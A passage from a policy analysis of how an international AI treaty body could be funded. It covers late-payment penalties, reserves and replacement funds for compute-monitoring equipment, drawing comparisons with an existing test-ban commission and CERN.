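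The computing figures assume an American share of 70%. Of these combinations, a coalition that pays into a fund is the safest financially. It is also the only one that could begin without new laws or a company's consent before governments agree on a text. However, nobody would be obliged to give it access.

### Penalties for late payment

The Commission takes away a late payer's vote, which has had little effect on the United States. In a body run by two states, the same penalty would be severe. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each Council member can veto decisions of the technical staff, including changes to the limits on training. The draft's funding article contains no penalty for late payment, but if the Commission's rule applied, the United States could lose its veto for owing a year's dues while China kept its own. An American government probably wouldn't accept that for long,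 and it could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

In a body with many members, the rule could depend on the size of the debt as well as its age. Suppose debts of up to $10,000 didn't count. In the $100 million example, Burundi could then miss nine yearly bills and still vote. The body would lose almost no money and would avoid disputes like the one that occupied the Commission in 2020.

Whatever limit members set on unpaid dues, some states will pay just enough to keep their vote. At the session that appointed the UN's AI panel, the General Assembly also noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had brought their debts below the UN's limit of two years' dues, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Under a two-year limit, the United States could owe the AI body nearly $44 million before losing its vote.

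Curl suggests denying non-paying members other benefits, such as scientific reports, model evaluations, emergency help or computing resources. The International Telecommunication Union already stops technical assistance to members that do not pay. This could work for services that a member wants but others do not depend on.

Withholding verification results would be dangerous. Inspections are meant to convince each state that the others are complying. An American government that could no longer see results from China would probably assume that China was not complying, and it could shut inspectors out of American data centres in return. The Commission has never withheld its data in this way, and an AI body has even more reason not to.

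### Reserves and replacement

A reserve would protect the body better than a penalty if a large contributor stopped paying. If every member paid an extra 22% of its first year's dues on joining, the body would have a $22 million reserve, enough to replace the American contribution for a year. Building the same reserve with a 5% surcharge would take more than four years, and the United States might stop paying before then.

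A reserve that covers one year of missed dues may not be enough, because the United States could owe the Commission more than a third of a year's budget by the end of 2026. A reserve also needs protection from members' claims to the money. The Commission's signatories kept their claim to $13.7 million of the 2022-2023 surplus, which would have covered more than half of the dues missing at the end of 2025.

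Reserves would also let the body be lenient when a member cannot pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its national research institutes and its dues to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN temporarily suspended the dues and kept Greece as a member, as Curl describes.

Replacing equipment would probably take a larger share of an AI body's budget than of the Commission's. If the body owns $40 million of monitoring equipment that lasts 20 years, it has to set aside $2 million a year to replace it. If new generations of chips make the equipment obsolete after four years, it has to set aside $10 million a year, a tenth of its budget. The Commission can save money by keeping old stations running, because an old seismometer still records earthquakes, but a device designed for one generation of chips may not work on the next.

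The amount of equipment to monitor could also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to a third every year. To keep catching the same capabilities, inspectors would have to lower their threshold from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. Without such restrictions, no realistic budget could cover the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart also warn that training spread over many locations could make verification much harder.

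Inspectors may have to change what they measure, too. The limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist would rely partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure does not depend on the later training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A body that bought equipment only to check loss might need different tools within a few years.

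Zero nominal growth would therefore hurt an AI body sooner than it has hurt the Commission. A separate replacement fund, like the Commission's Capital Investment Fund, would help if members added to it every year instead of waiting for equipment to fail. In the four-year example, a body that skipped its annual $10 million payment twice would have only half the money it needed to monitor the next generation of chips when they arrived.
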